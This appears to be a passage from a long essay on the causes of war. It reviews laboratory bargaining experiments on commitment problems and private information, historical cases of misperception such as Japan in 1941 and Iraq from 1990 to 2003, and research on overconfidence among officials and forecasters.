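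Hiding the costs did not significantly change how often war occurred. Across both enforcement conditions, war occurred in 39% of games with hidden costs and 40% with known costs.

### Why the test of hidden costs was weak

In the games without enforcement, the model predicted war whether or not the players knew each other's costs, so it predicted no added effect from hiding them. Hiding costs had no predicted effect in the games with enforcement either, because every player's cost was really 2. Those games otherwise look like a fairer test, because A faces the same choice as in Fearon's model between a larger share and a smaller chance of war.

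The formula in the supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* can be used to work out A's best demand. Suppose A knows that its own cost is 2 and thinks B's is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Demanding 5 points guarantees peace. Demanding 6 leads to war only if B's cost is 0, which gives A an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.4. Demanding 7 leads to war if B's cost is 0 or 1, which also averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.4. Demanding 8 averages only 5, so A should ask for 6 or 7. If B's cost is 2, it gets 3 points from war and at least 3 from either settlement, so there is no war, because the model assumes that B accepts when the two are equal.

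If the computer had actually drawn B's cost from the stated range, those demands would have caused war in one or two games out of five. Players who followed the model perfectly would therefore have produced no difference between known and hidden costs in Quek's experiment, even though hidden costs can cause war in that model.

The experiment could still have revealed an effect the model did not predict, for example if students who didn't know their opponent's cost had made reckless demands. With enforcement, the war rate was 6 percentage points higher when costs were hidden. A rough 95% confidence interval, which treats the games as independent, runs from about 6 points lower to 18 points higher. The results are compatible with no effect, but also with hidden costs doubling the war rate.

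Some of the wars were not caused by hidden costs or unenforceable promises. When costs were known and promises were enforced, the model predicted no war, but students still fought in 17% of games. Many of the early bargaining failures followed offers that gave B exactly what it could get by fighting, so B lost nothing by refusing. Such offers preceded 67% of the failures under enforcement in the first round, all of them in the second and 80% in the third. By the last three of the ten rounds, the war rate under enforcement had fallen to 6%.

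The game also left out much of what the informational account describes. Players could not send messages, so B could not bluff about its cost or try to prove that it was tough. The hidden fact was the cost of war, although hidden strength is the harder case in theory. Power also shifted in every game, so Quek had no condition in which hidden costs were the only difficulty. The shift should not have mattered to a rational B under enforcement, but the experiment provides no way to confirm that it didn't.

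Quek limited his result to private information about "non-catastrophic" costs and wrote that it did not necessarily disprove the model. He had also expected hidden costs to have a weaker effect, because in theory they create a risk of war, while the commitment problem in his game makes war certain. The experiment is good evidence that people fight when they cannot rely on a promise. It gives little reason to think that commitment problems matter more than private information, because it switched the commitment problem completely on and off but hid only a modest difference in costs.

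### Shifting power without secrets

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied commitment problems using a game with no private information, played at a Chinese university. A rising player offers a declining player part of 10 tokens, and then part of another 10. The declining player can accept each offer or fight for all 20. In the basic version, the declining player has an 80% chance of winning at first and 30% later, and fighting costs each side 5 tokens.

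An early war is therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player can hand over at most 10 in the first stage and has no reason to give anything in the second, so the theory predicts war. If the declining player's initial chance is 70%, war is worth only 9 tokens and an offer of 9 or 10 should prevent it. Abbink and colleagues tried several other changes to the basic game.

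| Version of the game | Model's prediction | Early wars |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | War | 57% |
| Smaller shift in power | No war | 41% |
| Binding second offer | No war | 44% |
| Players exchange messages first | War | 29% |
| Same partner throughout | War | 37% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | No war | 27% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 72% |

The smaller shift, the binding offer and the changes in cost all moved the war rate in the direction the theory predicts. But the binding offer lowered it by only 12 percentage points, compared with 39 for enforcement in Quek's game, partly because rising players often failed to use their power to commit. In 42% of games with a binding second offer, the two offers totaled less than the 11 tokens the declining player could expect from war.

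Even when binding offers were 11 tokens or more, declining players fought 32% of the time. Neither hidden information nor a broken promise can explain those wars. Abbink and colleagues suggest that players also cared about fairness. When fighting cost 9 tokens, 7 tokens should have been enough to prevent a war, but declining players tended to hold out for 10, half the total.

Talking reduced war more than a binding offer did, although nothing the players said was enforceable. Abbink and colleagues doubt that trust was responsible, because the rising player's announced plan for the second stage had little effect on whether the declining player fought. But some pairs who exchanged messages settled on two offers of 5 tokens, which is a bad deal for the declining player unless the rising player keeps its word. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 only 31% of the time after exchanging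 messages, compared with 66% in the basic game, so some players apparently did trust a promise that is worthless in theory.

*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) tested a situation close to Powell's example of two states drawing lots for a holy city. Players could settle a dispute by flipping a coin, but the loser was free to ignore the result and fight. Powell's reasoning suggests that such an agreement would fail, but Abbink and colleagues report that it still reduced conflict.

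Playing repeatedly with the same partner also made war less common, which might seem to contradict *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011). In Tingley's game, players divide a resource while their bargaining strength changes, and after each round the game has either a 30% or a 70% chance of continuing. Preventive wars were more common at 70%. This agrees with Powell's model, in which patient states tolerate only smaller shifts in power.

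The two experiments lengthened the future in different ways. In Abbink and colleagues' version, the same pair played a fresh game with a new prize each time, so players could build a reputation without having more to lose from any single shift in power. In Tingley's game, a longer future made the shift itself more important. Quek pointed out that both of Tingley's conditions had the commitment problem, since the game might continue in either. Tingley's results can therefore show that a longer future makes the problem worse, but not how much peace would follow if the problem disappeared.

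### How players deal with hidden information

Private information plays a larger role in economists' bargaining experiments than in Quek's. Quek reviews these experiments and reports that talks generally break down more often when one side knows something the other doesn't, citing Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher's study of strikes. The size of the effect seems to depend on what is hidden and how the parties bargain, and support for specific theoretical predictions is sometimes weak.

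In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (2010), Tingley and Wang examined whether players learn what they should from a rival's behaviour. One player decides whether to challenge, the other decides whether to resist, and the challenger then fights or backs down. Each player has a private value for war, which may be positive or negative and averages zero across players. Tingley and Wang asked players to estimate their opponent's value and paid them for accuracy.

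When backing down was expensive, a challenge was a fairly reliable sign of resolve. Challengers' values averaged 0.75, and opponents estimated 0.77. When backing down was cheap, more players with low values issued challenges, so the average fell to 0.45, while opponents estimated 0.58. The students therefore understood that a challenge meant less when backing down was cheap, but they still somewhat overestimated challengers' values.

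Players made larger errors about rivals who gave way. When players lost little by backing down, those who chose not to resist had an average value of −1.93, but their opponents estimated it at −1.18. This error is systematic, and the informational account assumes that players don't make systematic errors. But the error was to overrate the rival's resolve, which would tend to make a player more cautious in a later dispute. It also could not affect the game in which it occurred, because the game ended when a player chose not to resist.

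The estimates players made after receiving a challenge mattered most for war, and those estimates were fairly accurate. This gives the informational account some support in a simple game with known odds. But both players had private values in every version, so the experiment cannot show how much less they would have fought if they had known each other's values.

Tingley and a colleague also ran a deterrence experiment, which suggested that verbal messages may matter even when they cost the sender nothing. Messages had an effect in Abbink and colleagues' game too, so the lack of messages in Quek's experiment is a more serious limitation than Fearon's model would suggest.

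### From students to states

*Rationalist Experiments on War* defends the use of students by arguing that Fearon's models apply to decision-makers in general. This argument works better for finding faults in a model than for confirming it. If students who understand a game keep fighting when the model predicts peace, the model is missing something about how people bargain. But national leaders, who have advisers, rivals at home and long experience of bargaining, may behave differently even if students do what the model predicts.

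Governments also make many of these decisions in groups. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, had teams play a crisis game and varied their size and voting rules. Behaviour differed from the standard equilibrium prediction, which assumes a single rational player on each side.

Money is a poor substitute for lives, but Quek argues that small stakes may make the commitment problem look less serious than it is, because people may be less trusting when a broken promise could kill them. The wording of a game may also affect how people play. Quek told students that they were national leaders and used the word "war", partly to discourage them from being generous to their opponents, while Abbink and colleagues called their players Person A and Person B. The difference in wording may help explain why the two experiments found effects of such different sizes,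 but their rules and payoffs also differed.

An experiment cannot show how often real states face the situation it creates. The experimenter chooses how far power shifts, how much each side knows and what war costs, and the amount of fighting depends on those choices. In Abbink and colleagues' game, cutting the cost of fighting from 9 tokens to 1 raised the rate of early war from 27% to 72%.

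## Case histories: misperception and spirals of mistrust

Historians can often read what leaders wrote and said before a crisis became a war, and these records can show why a government was wrong about its rival. The rival may have hidden something, or the government may have misread evidence it already had. Fearon's account covers errors about hidden facts, in which a state makes a reasonable bet and loses. But if state A's spies send home good evidence that state B is tough, and A dismisses it because it has always thought B was soft, A's error is misperception, and sending more spies will not correct it.

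### How beliefs filter evidence

The best-known account of such errors is Robert Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. He returned to the subject in *War and Misperception* (1988). He argued that leaders interpret a rival's actions in light of what they already believe. Shortly before the Spanish-American War, for example, President McKinley gave a speech that he thought strongly warned Spain to make major concessions over Cuba or face American intervention. The Spanish were more worried that the United States would help the Cuban rebels, so they searched the speech for signs of that and skimmed the paragraphs he considered vital.

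Jervis also argued in the 1976 book that governments see a rival's behaviour as more unified and planned than it is, so a careless remark by one minister can look like part of a strategy.

Jervis thought that states overestimate the hostility of others more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume that everyone else knows it too. In 1950, as American troops in Korea moved towards the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. When China did intervene, American leaders could see no reason for it except unremitting hostility. India had understood China's point of view in 1950, but when China attacked India in 1962, the Indians thought the attack was unprovoked and concluded that future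 cooperation was impossible.

Threatening acts are also more dramatic than cooperative ones. An invasion or a new missile gets attention, whereas the Soviet withdrawal from Finland after the Second World War made little impression in Washington. Leaders sometimes interpret a cooperative step as a threat, as Secretary of State John Foster Dulles did when Nikita Khrushchev cut Soviet forces in the mid-1950s.

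These examples show that the errors happen, but not how often. Jervis also knew of opposite cases, in which states overestimated an adversary's fear. In the 1930s the British thought German hostility came largely from a fear of encirclement, and before the 1973 war the Israelis believed that Egypt feared an attack. He called such cases rare, but he had no count of either kind.

### Firmness or reassurance

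Two models trace conflict to opposite errors about a rival. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences, but each mistakes the other's defensive steps for hostile ones and responds with similar steps. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight to keep what they have.

The models lead to opposite advice. If the rival is an aggressor, a concession may look like weakness, so the threatened state should arm and make its commitments plain. If the rival is afraid, arming and issuing threats will confirm its fears, so the state should reassure it instead. Jervis pointed out that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about what a particular rival wants, so someone could consistently recommend firmness towards one state and conciliation towards another.

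The American official Richard Perle thought the United States could avoid this choice. He reasoned that an arms build-up would be necessary if the Soviet Union was aggressive and would only waste money if it was not. But a build-up could also frighten a peaceful Soviet Union into arming. Jervis wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if they rested on a wrong guess, which meant combining threats with credible reassurance. He admitted that neither leaders nor scholars had worked out how to do this.

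Growing hostility does not show which model fits, because different models can explain the same sequence of moves. The historian Patrice Higonnet argued that nobody wanted the Seven Years' War, and that France and Britain had magnified an insignificant quarrel by responding to each other's moves. Geoffrey Blainey replied that control of North America was at stake from the beginning. He thought the violence started small because each side expected the other not to fight hard, and grew as they found out otherwise.

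### When a misperception causes a war

A state that starts a war and loses has not necessarily misperceived its chances. Levy (1983), in *Misperception and the Causes of War*, cites a count in which the states that started interstate wars since 1816 lost 30 to 35% of them. If every one of these initiators had correctly put its chance of winning at two in three, about a third would still have lost.

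Levy therefore proposed a stricter test for estimates of military strength. The estimate must be incorrect, and at least one of three further conditions must hold:

- the leaders were insensitive to the uncertainties and risks;
- psychological, institutional or cultural influences significantly distorted the estimate;
- the estimate was grossly inaccurate, and chance does not seem to have played a significant part.

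The last condition is the weakest, because a rival that hides its strength well can also cause a gross error.

Even a clear misperception may not have caused the war that followed. To show that it did, a historian has to judge what the leaders would have done if they had known the truth, which archives don't record. When leaders strike first because they overrate a rival's hostility, the deeper causes of the crisis may have produced both the mistaken belief and the attack.

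Levy adds that the historian must specify when the belief was held. Suppose A arms because it wrongly thinks B is hostile, and B becomes hostile in response. A's belief was false at first but true by the end, so a historian who looks only at the final weeks will find no misperception.

Misperception can also keep the peace. A state that underestimates a rival's hostility may make friendly gestures that pacify the rival. Van Evera (2018), in the lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, adds that a state unaware that it is insecure may refrain from a war it might otherwise have started. He still thinks misperception raises the risk of war more often than it lowers it. This is hard to check, because wars that did not happen leave historians less to study.

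Jervis asked whether misperceptions caused the First World War. Germany expected Britain to stay neutral, and had some hope of keeping France and even Russia out as well. He suspected that this mattered little, because Germany would probably have gone to war knowing that it would face all three. He thought the belief that the war would be short mattered more, because leaders who knew it would last four years would have preferred to make concessions. Private information cannot explain this error, since no government knew how long the war would last. All sides underestimated the cost of war, which made the bargaining range look narrower than it was. For the Second World War, Jervis concluded, much as Powell did, that correcting the misperceptions would not have kept the peace.

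### Spirals between rational states

Accounts of spirals usually blame psychological bias for the growing suspicion. Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that suspicion can grow without it. In his model, each of two states is either greedy (it wants to expand) or a security seeker (it wants only to be safe). Neither knows the other's type or what the other thinks of it. Each receives private, fallible intelligence about the other, which makes it either fearful or trusting. Both then decide whether to arm, and either can attack. Striking first brings an advantage, without which two security seekers would have no reason to fight.

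In a made-up example, one state in four is greedy, and intelligence about a state's type is right three times in four. A security seeker, A, should put the chance that B is greedy at 50% after a bad report about B and at 10% after a good one.

Suppose greedy states always arm, while security seekers arm only if they are afraid. A knows it is harmless, but also knows there is a one in four chance that faulty intelligence has led B to think A is greedy. A security-seeking B will therefore arm a quarter of the time, and A should revise its beliefs as follows.

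| A's first report on B | Chance that B is greedy, before B acts | If B arms | If B does not arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Good | 10% | 31% | 0% |

Now suppose that each state gets $50 from peace, $44 from striking first, $36 from being struck first and $40 from a war in which both attack at once. A does better by attacking if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to attack. If greedy states are sure to attack eventually, a fearful A will wait at first, because it puts the danger at 50%, but will attack once B's arming raises that estimate above 60%. If B is also a security seeker with a bad report, it will reason the same way, and the two will go to war although both wanted only to be safe. This happens to one in sixteen pairs of security seekers.

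Neither state has misread anything. Of the rivals that arm against a fearful A, four in five are greedy. The spiral comes from private information about what a state wants, not about how strong it is.

Bias could still make such wars much more common. Suppose A assumes, as Acheson did, that the other side knows A is harmless. A then thinks a security-seeking B would have no reason to arm, so it takes B's arming as proof of greed. Even a trusting A goes from thinking there is a 10% chance that B is greedy to being certain of it, and attacks. If both states think this way and nothing else changes, seven in sixteen pairs of security seekers go to war.

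To show that bias contributed to a spiral, a historian therefore has to find behavior that rational suspicion could not produce. If a rival's arming makes a rational state more suspicious, the rival's failure to arm must make it less suspicious. In the table, A's suspicion falls to zero when B does not arm. A government that treats both an arms build-up and an arms cut as proof of hostility violates this rule, so Dulles's reaction to Khrushchev's cuts is better evidence of bias than the Cold War arms race is.

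Dulles could reasonably have ignored the cuts if he thought the Soviet Union gave up nothing by making them. Kydd notes that an aggressive state will readily imitate a concession with no military value, while a very large concession endangers the state that makes it. A reassuring step therefore has to be big enough to matter militarily but not so big that it is dangerous. In his model, weak states and those that would lose a lot from arms races and war are especially likely to hold back from arming to show that they mean no harm.

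### Japan in 1941

Relations between Japan and the United States worsened throughout the 1930s. In 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, and four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Jervis argued that the threats mostly revealed a conflict that already existed, even though the sequence looks like a spiral. Japan would rather risk defeat than give up its dominance of China, and the United States would rather fight than let Japan keep it.

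The Japanese wrongly thought the United States would be willing to fight a limited war and lose it, so they overestimated their chance of victory. But Jervis did not think they needed to expect victory to attack. They believed that leaving China meant sacrificing the nation's survival, so even a poor chance in war looked better than the settlement on offer.

Quek checked his laboratory results against the same decision. He compared the Japanese government's deliberations before and after the oil embargo, and reported in *Rationalist Experiments on War* that the historical evidence agreed with the experiments. His thesis examines how governments decided on three wars and surveys all the international wars fought in East Asia over a century. He found strong support for the commitment problem and less clear evidence about private information.

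The comparison is useful because the embargo changed Japan's prospects much faster than it could have changed Japan's aims. A navy that cannot replace its oil grows weaker every month, so Japan would have had to bargain later from a worse position. Powell's reasoning shows how this can lead a state to fight even when it expects to lose. Suppose Japan had a 30% chance of winning a $100 prize immediately and no chance later, and expected war to destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting at once would be worth 0.3 × $80 = $24. If Japan waited, its rival could take $80 by force, so it would leave Japan at most $20.

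Misperception can decide whether Japan goes to war in this example. If war would really destroy half of the prize, fighting is worth only $15 to Japan, and its rival could later secure no more than $50, which leaves room for a settlement. The commitment problem gives Japan a reason to fight soon, but in this case it would do so only because it mistakenly expected a limited war.

Jervis and Quek both play down hidden information, but their explanations differ. If a commitment problem caused the war, Japan should have been willing to compromise over China in return for a reliable guarantee of oil and security. On Jervis's account, no guarantee would have been enough, because the two governments wanted incompatible things. Other scholars stress how far people will go to avoid a loss, which could explain why Japan valued its position in China so highly.

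### Iraq from 1990 to 2003

Duelfer and Dyson (2011), in *Chronic Misperception and International Conflict*, describe the long conflict between the United States and Iraq as a classic case of misperception. Charles Duelfer had unusual access to both sides. He was deputy head of the UN weapons inspections in the 1990s, and after the invasion he led the American team that investigated Iraq's weapons programmes and questioned the captured Iraqi leaders. He and Dyson argue that neither side would have chosen the conflict if it had known all the relevant information about the other.

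That argument alone does not distinguish misperception from private information, since Fearon's account also implies that fully informed states would have settled. Evidence of how each side used the information it had is more helpful. Some of this evidence comes from Iraqi recordings and minutes that American forces captured. The journalist Steve Coll sued the Defense Department for access to them and used them in his book *The Achilles Trap* (2024), which Joseph Stieb of the US Naval War College reviewed for War on the Rocks in *The Icarus Trap*.

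The deterrence model fits the beginning of the conflict. The United States sent no clear warning before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and Saddam Hussein thought he could get away with it. He later asked his interrogators why they had not told him that they did not want him to go in. Shortly before the American-led coalition attacked to drive Iraq out, Secretary of State James Baker threatened to eliminate the regime if it used chemical or biological weapons, and Saddam did not use them.

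After the war, the UN kept sanctions in place until inspectors could confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. When Iraq obstructed one of the first inspections and hid material, the Security Council responded by sending two Swedish diplomats to Baghdad. According to Duelfer and Dyson, Saddam concluded that the Council would not go back to war to enforce disarmament, and from then on he treated inspections as bargaining in which he should give up no more than he had to. His conclusion was reasonable given what the Council had done, but it became a misperception when he held on to it after conditions had changed.

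Iraq also had reason to doubt that disarming would end the sanctions. The UN resolutions provided for lifting them once the inspectors were satisfied, but American leaders said sanctions would stay until Saddam was gone. In 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright offered dialogue only with a "successor regime". Iraqi officials asked inspectors and foreign governments which policy was real and received contradictory answers. Saddam told his advisers that if sanctions were going to continue anyway, Iraq was better off without the sacrifices. A commitment problem explains this step well, because Iraq could not rely on the promise to lift sanctions.

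Private information explains part of what went wrong with the inspections. In the summer of 1991, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel ordered the destruction of Iraq's remaining weapons but kept no records that could prove it. Iraq later said truthfully that the weapons were gone, but it would have said the same if it still had them. When it revealed more about its past biological weapons programme in 1995, the inspectors became more certain that it was hiding something. They were not necessarily biased, because Iraq had just shown how much it had been able to conceal and had destroyed the evidence that might have cleared it.

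Iraq's security service added to the suspicion by moving documents and blocking inspectors. It did this partly to protect Saddam, who had reason to think that the United States was trying to overthrow him and that the inspectors endangered him. American officials assumed it was protecting weapons. This is close to the spiral model, except that Saddam's fear was partly justified.

The clearest Iraqi misperception concerned what the Americans knew. Duelfer (2010) writes in the Foreign Service Journal that American forces found no militarily significant stocks of such weapons when they occupied Baghdad. When Saddam's government made critical decisions about the inspectors in 1998, it assumed Washington already knew that Iraq had none. But according to Duelfer, the United States lost almost all knowledge of events inside Iraq once the inspectors left that year. In the informational account, a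 state knows it has a secret and decides whether to reveal it, but Saddam seems to have thought he had no secret. Coll traces this to Saddam's belief that the CIA was all-powerful and could not have been wrong about something so important.

Saddam then failed to see how the attacks of 11 September 2001 had changed American policy. He still believed that the United States was weak and that countries such as Russia and China would rescue him. According to Levy, mistaken beliefs about what third states will do are among the misperceptions most likely to lead to war.

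Officials in Washington discounted evidence available to them. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no significant weapons programmes, even at sites the CIA had told them to search. They also contradicted the American claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were evidence of a weapons programme. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, warned against drawing conclusions from these findings in a totalitarian state. She had a point, because inspectors would also find nothing if a government hid its weapons well. But the CIA had chosen those sites because it expected to find something there, so the failed searches should have lowered its confidence at least a little.

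Stieb doubts that the administration was trying to learn anything. He thinks President Bush had effectively decided on regime change before the inspectors returned, and agreed to the inspections mainly to win support for a war. Duelfer has said that the case about Iraq's weapons was not a lie but "just wrong", and a commentary in the Foreign Policy Association's *On WMD and the Origins of the Iraq War* agrees that Bush and his colleagues believed the essence of what they said. Coll accuses them of exaggerating the evidence. Both can be true, since officials who are sure of a conclusion may see little harm in overstating the case for it.

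If the administration also had other reasons to fight, knowing the truth about the weapons might not have prevented the war. Stieb cites Ahsan Butt's argument that the United States wanted to demonstrate its resolve to states that sponsored terrorism, and adds that Bush and others hoped to establish democracy in Iraq. A concession from Saddam would not have demonstrated that resolve, because doing so required a war. As with a leader who gains politically from fighting, if the benefit of war is large enough, there is no settlement that both sides prefer to it. Stieb accepts that perfect knowledge might have prevented the invasion, but thinks Americans fooled themselves more than Saddam fooled them.

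### What one war can show

Gartzke warned that a case study cannot show why conditions that led to war in one place left another at peace. His warning holds for misperception in the case of Iraq. American leaders already believed in 1998 that Saddam was keeping some of his weapons programmes, but they did not invade for more than four years. Several American allies also misread Iraq's behaviour, but did not take as hard a line. Because the mistaken belief lasted for years and was shared by several governments, it cannot by itself explain why one government went to war in 2003. The obvious candidate for the missing cause is the change in American attitudes after September 2001.

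Comparisons like these answer part of Gartzke's objection. They compare a war with peaceful periods in the same relationship, or with other governments that had similar beliefs, much as Quek compared Japan's deliberations before and after the embargo. They cannot show how often a given misperception leads to war, and other things also changed between 1998 and 2003. In the later review chapter *War and Peace*, Levy distinguished why a particular war began from why war breaks out at some times and places and not others, and argued that these questions call for different methods. Case histories are better suited to explaining particular wars, while most of Gartzke's criticism concerns the second question.

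His deeper argument, that nothing systematic separates crises that end in war from those that do not, applies only to rational states. He quotes Fearon's remark that scholars could predict outcomes better than leaders only if leaders had "significant cognitive biases". Jervis claims that they do. If he is right, researchers should be able to find a pattern by comparing how leaders saw their rivals in many crises, including those that ended peacefully. But Jervis conceded that historians and political scientists are drawn to studying conflict, and know little about whether states on good terms see each other accurately. He suspected that such states stay on good terms more because of routine and limits on what they can do than because they understand each other accurately.

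## Overconfidence in wargames, surveys and forecasts

Jervis drew his examples from famous crises, where historians know who was wrong. Psychologists can ask many people to make the same judgement, compare the answers with the truth, and see whether the errors tend in one direction. The error they most often connect with war is overconfidence, but they have used the word for three different things. Moore and Healy gave each its own name in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008).

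Overestimation means overrating one's own performance, as when a student who got three answers right thinks she got five. Overplacement means overrating oneself relative to others, and overprecision means being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy found under the word "overconfidence" examined overestimation, and only 5% examined overplacement. More than a hundred other articles studied overplacement under a different name.

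### Which kind could start a war

Victory depends on being stronger than the other side, so overplacement is the most direct danger. In Fearon's $100 dispute, war costs each state $20. If each state puts its own chance of winning at 75%, each values war at $55, and no division of the $100 satisfies both. With these costs, the bargaining range disappears when the two states' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140%.

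Overestimation alone does less harm. A general who overrates both armies equally still has the odds right. But he may also expect to win more quickly and cheaply than he will, which raises the value he puts on war. Suppose two states are in a dispute over $100, each thinks fighting would cost it only $5, and both know the odds are even. Each then values war at $45, so they can still settle. But they have little room for error about who would win, because the range of deals both would accept disappears once their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 110%.

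Overprecision can turn weak evidence into mutual optimism. Suppose each state's exercises go well, and the results justify believing it has a 60% chance of winning. Each should value war at $40, so they can settle. If both overestimate how reliable the results are and put their chances at 80%, each values war at $60, so they cannot settle. When both sets of exercises go badly, overprecision makes both states too pessimistic, but they would have settled anyway.

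### Hard tasks and easy ones

Moore and Healy's theory suggests that two sides will not necessarily both expect victory just because the outcome is hard to judge. People know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so they rely on their prior expectations, and they do this more when judging others than when judging themselves.

Suppose a player expects everyone to score about 5 out of 10 on a quiz that turns out to be very hard. She scores 1 but has only a rough sense that she did badly, so she might guess that she got 2 and that other people got 3. She has overestimated her score but still thinks she did worse than the others. If the quiz is easy instead and she scores 9, the same reasoning might lead her to guess 8 for herself and 7 for everyone else.

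Moore and Healy tested this on 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University, each of whom took 18 ten-question quizzes. They estimated their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier player. They earned money for accurate estimates as well as for good scores. The table gives the errors in the estimates they made after taking each quiz but before seeing the answers.

| Quiz | Average score | Error about own score | Error about own lead over the other player |
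|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The pattern did not fade with practice. Moore and Healy review other experiments that also found pessimism about difficult contests. In one, the average student thought they had only a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. This pessimism can also appear when people have to act on their beliefs. Collins's *Overconfidence* describes a market-entry experiment in which too few people entered when the competition looked difficult.

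If governments reason in the same way, a war that looks unexpectedly difficult should make each side underrate its chances. The danger is greater when both armies do better in exercises than they expected and neither sees the other's results, because each may conclude that it has an advantage.

This kind of overplacement does not require bias. A rational player with the same information would also think she had beaten the others on an easy quiz, because she knows more about how she did than about how they did. The error therefore fits the informational account. Moore and Healy do not claim that people are perfectly rational, and their theory requires only that people adjust their beliefs in the right direction.

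Their theory does not explain overprecision, which appeared at every level of difficulty. Participants gave ranges of scores that they were about 90% sure contained the right one, but only 73% of the ranges did.

### Confidence and attack in a wargame

In 2006 Dominic Johnson and colleagues tested whether confident people are more aggressive, in an experiment called *Overconfidence in Wargames*. Players led rival countries in a simulated crisis, and each predicted their own rank among the 200 players. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100th. Players who later started a war had predicted they would rank 60th on average, compared with 75th for those who avoided war.

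The players who expected to do best tended to do worst, which suggests that their confidence was misplaced. If they had private information that gave them good reason to expect success, such as long experience with strategy games, they should have done better than the rest. This finding is not conclusive, because starting a war may itself have lowered a player's score.

Both groups overplaced themselves, so overplacement alone did not make people attack, and the gap between the groups was only 15 places. The experiment also did not set how confident each player was. Someone who enjoys competition may be both more confident and more willing to fight, even if confidence has no effect on the decision. Men were more overconfident than women, but within each sex, testosterone levels did not predict how well players expected to do.

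The wargame's players overrated themselves before they had any results to misread. Moore and Healy's participants, by contrast, expected before each quiz to do exactly as well as other people, so something outside Moore and Healy's theory must have made the wargame's players optimistic. Some people may like to think they will win, and Moore and Healy acknowledge that their theory leaves out such motives.

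### How well officials judge uncertainty

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Jeffrey Friedman surveyed people much closer to real decisions about war. They were 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, surveyed between 2015 and 2023 while studying at four defence colleges. Nearly three-quarters were serving military officers, and the rest were civilians. Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined.

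When officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain that a statement was true or false, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they were far too certain of their judgments.

Friedman scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time would score about 0.35. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials scored worse than 0.25. 96% of officials would have scored better if they had been less certain in every answer.

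The officials did about as well as 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, were much better calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities were closer to how often events occurred. When they gave an event a 95% chance, it happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials.

Each answer in the survey concerned a single statement. Moore and Healy point out that this common method cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because someone who is too sure of an answer also overestimates how well they did. The survey also didn't measure overplacement, the form of overconfidence most likely to make both sides expect victory.

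A second experiment within the survey came closer to that. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. Only one could be true, so the two groups' average answers should have added up to about 100%. Across 280 questions in this part of the survey, the averages added up to 110%. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a suggested statement is true than reasons why it is false.

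Friedman suggests that this tendency could contribute to mutual optimism before wars, because each government asks whether its own side will win. But the measured effect is small. Two states whose estimates add up to 110% can still settle the $100 dispute, where bargaining fails only if the total exceeds 140%. A total of 110% would rule out a settlement only if fighting cost each state less than $5. Leaders might be more biased about their own armies than about militant groups abroad, but the survey did not test this.

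Friedman also had some officials, chosen at random, read before they began that earlier participants had been overconfident and that almost all would have scored better with less certainty. They spent two minutes on this on average. The 689 officials in this group scored 0.274, and the 643 others scored 0.291. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but even the trained group did worse than if they had answered 50% throughout. Friedman attributes 91% of the improvement to greater caution. He tested the officials only once, so he could not tell how long the improvement would last.

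### Analysts who were too cautious

Advice to be less certain helps only people who are too certain. In a 2014 study, David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East division of Canada's Intelligence Secretariat and found them systematically underconfident. Events the analysts thought likely tended to happen more often than they had forecast.

The analysts made these forecasts as part of their work, so the results are better evidence about professional intelligence than a classroom survey. But the forecasts came from one office, and other studies of official forecasts found different results. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were overconfident at first but improved over time. Another study of 99 forecasts by American analysts found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence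 on others.

Organisational setting may explain the difference between the Canadian analysts and Friedman's officials. Analysts have time to deliberate, superiors who review their work, and reason to fear being blamed for a confident mistake. Friedman suggests that an organisation can correct, or even overcorrect, its members' natural overconfidence. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* argues that indiscriminate warnings against overconfidence will mainly make analysts underconfident and their reports less useful to decision-makers.

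Underconfident advice would not always prevent war, because pulling every estimate towards 50% can encourage risks as well as discourage them. Suppose state A is choosing between the safe $70 demand and the risky $90 demand described earlier, which is better only if the chance that B is soft is above two in three. If the evidence supports an 80% chance and cautious analysts report 60%, A makes the safe demand and avoids a war that it would have risked. But if the evidence in some other crisis supports only a 20% chance that a rival will back down, and analysts report 40%, a bold demand looks more attractive than it should.

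### Whether harder evidence makes the bias worse

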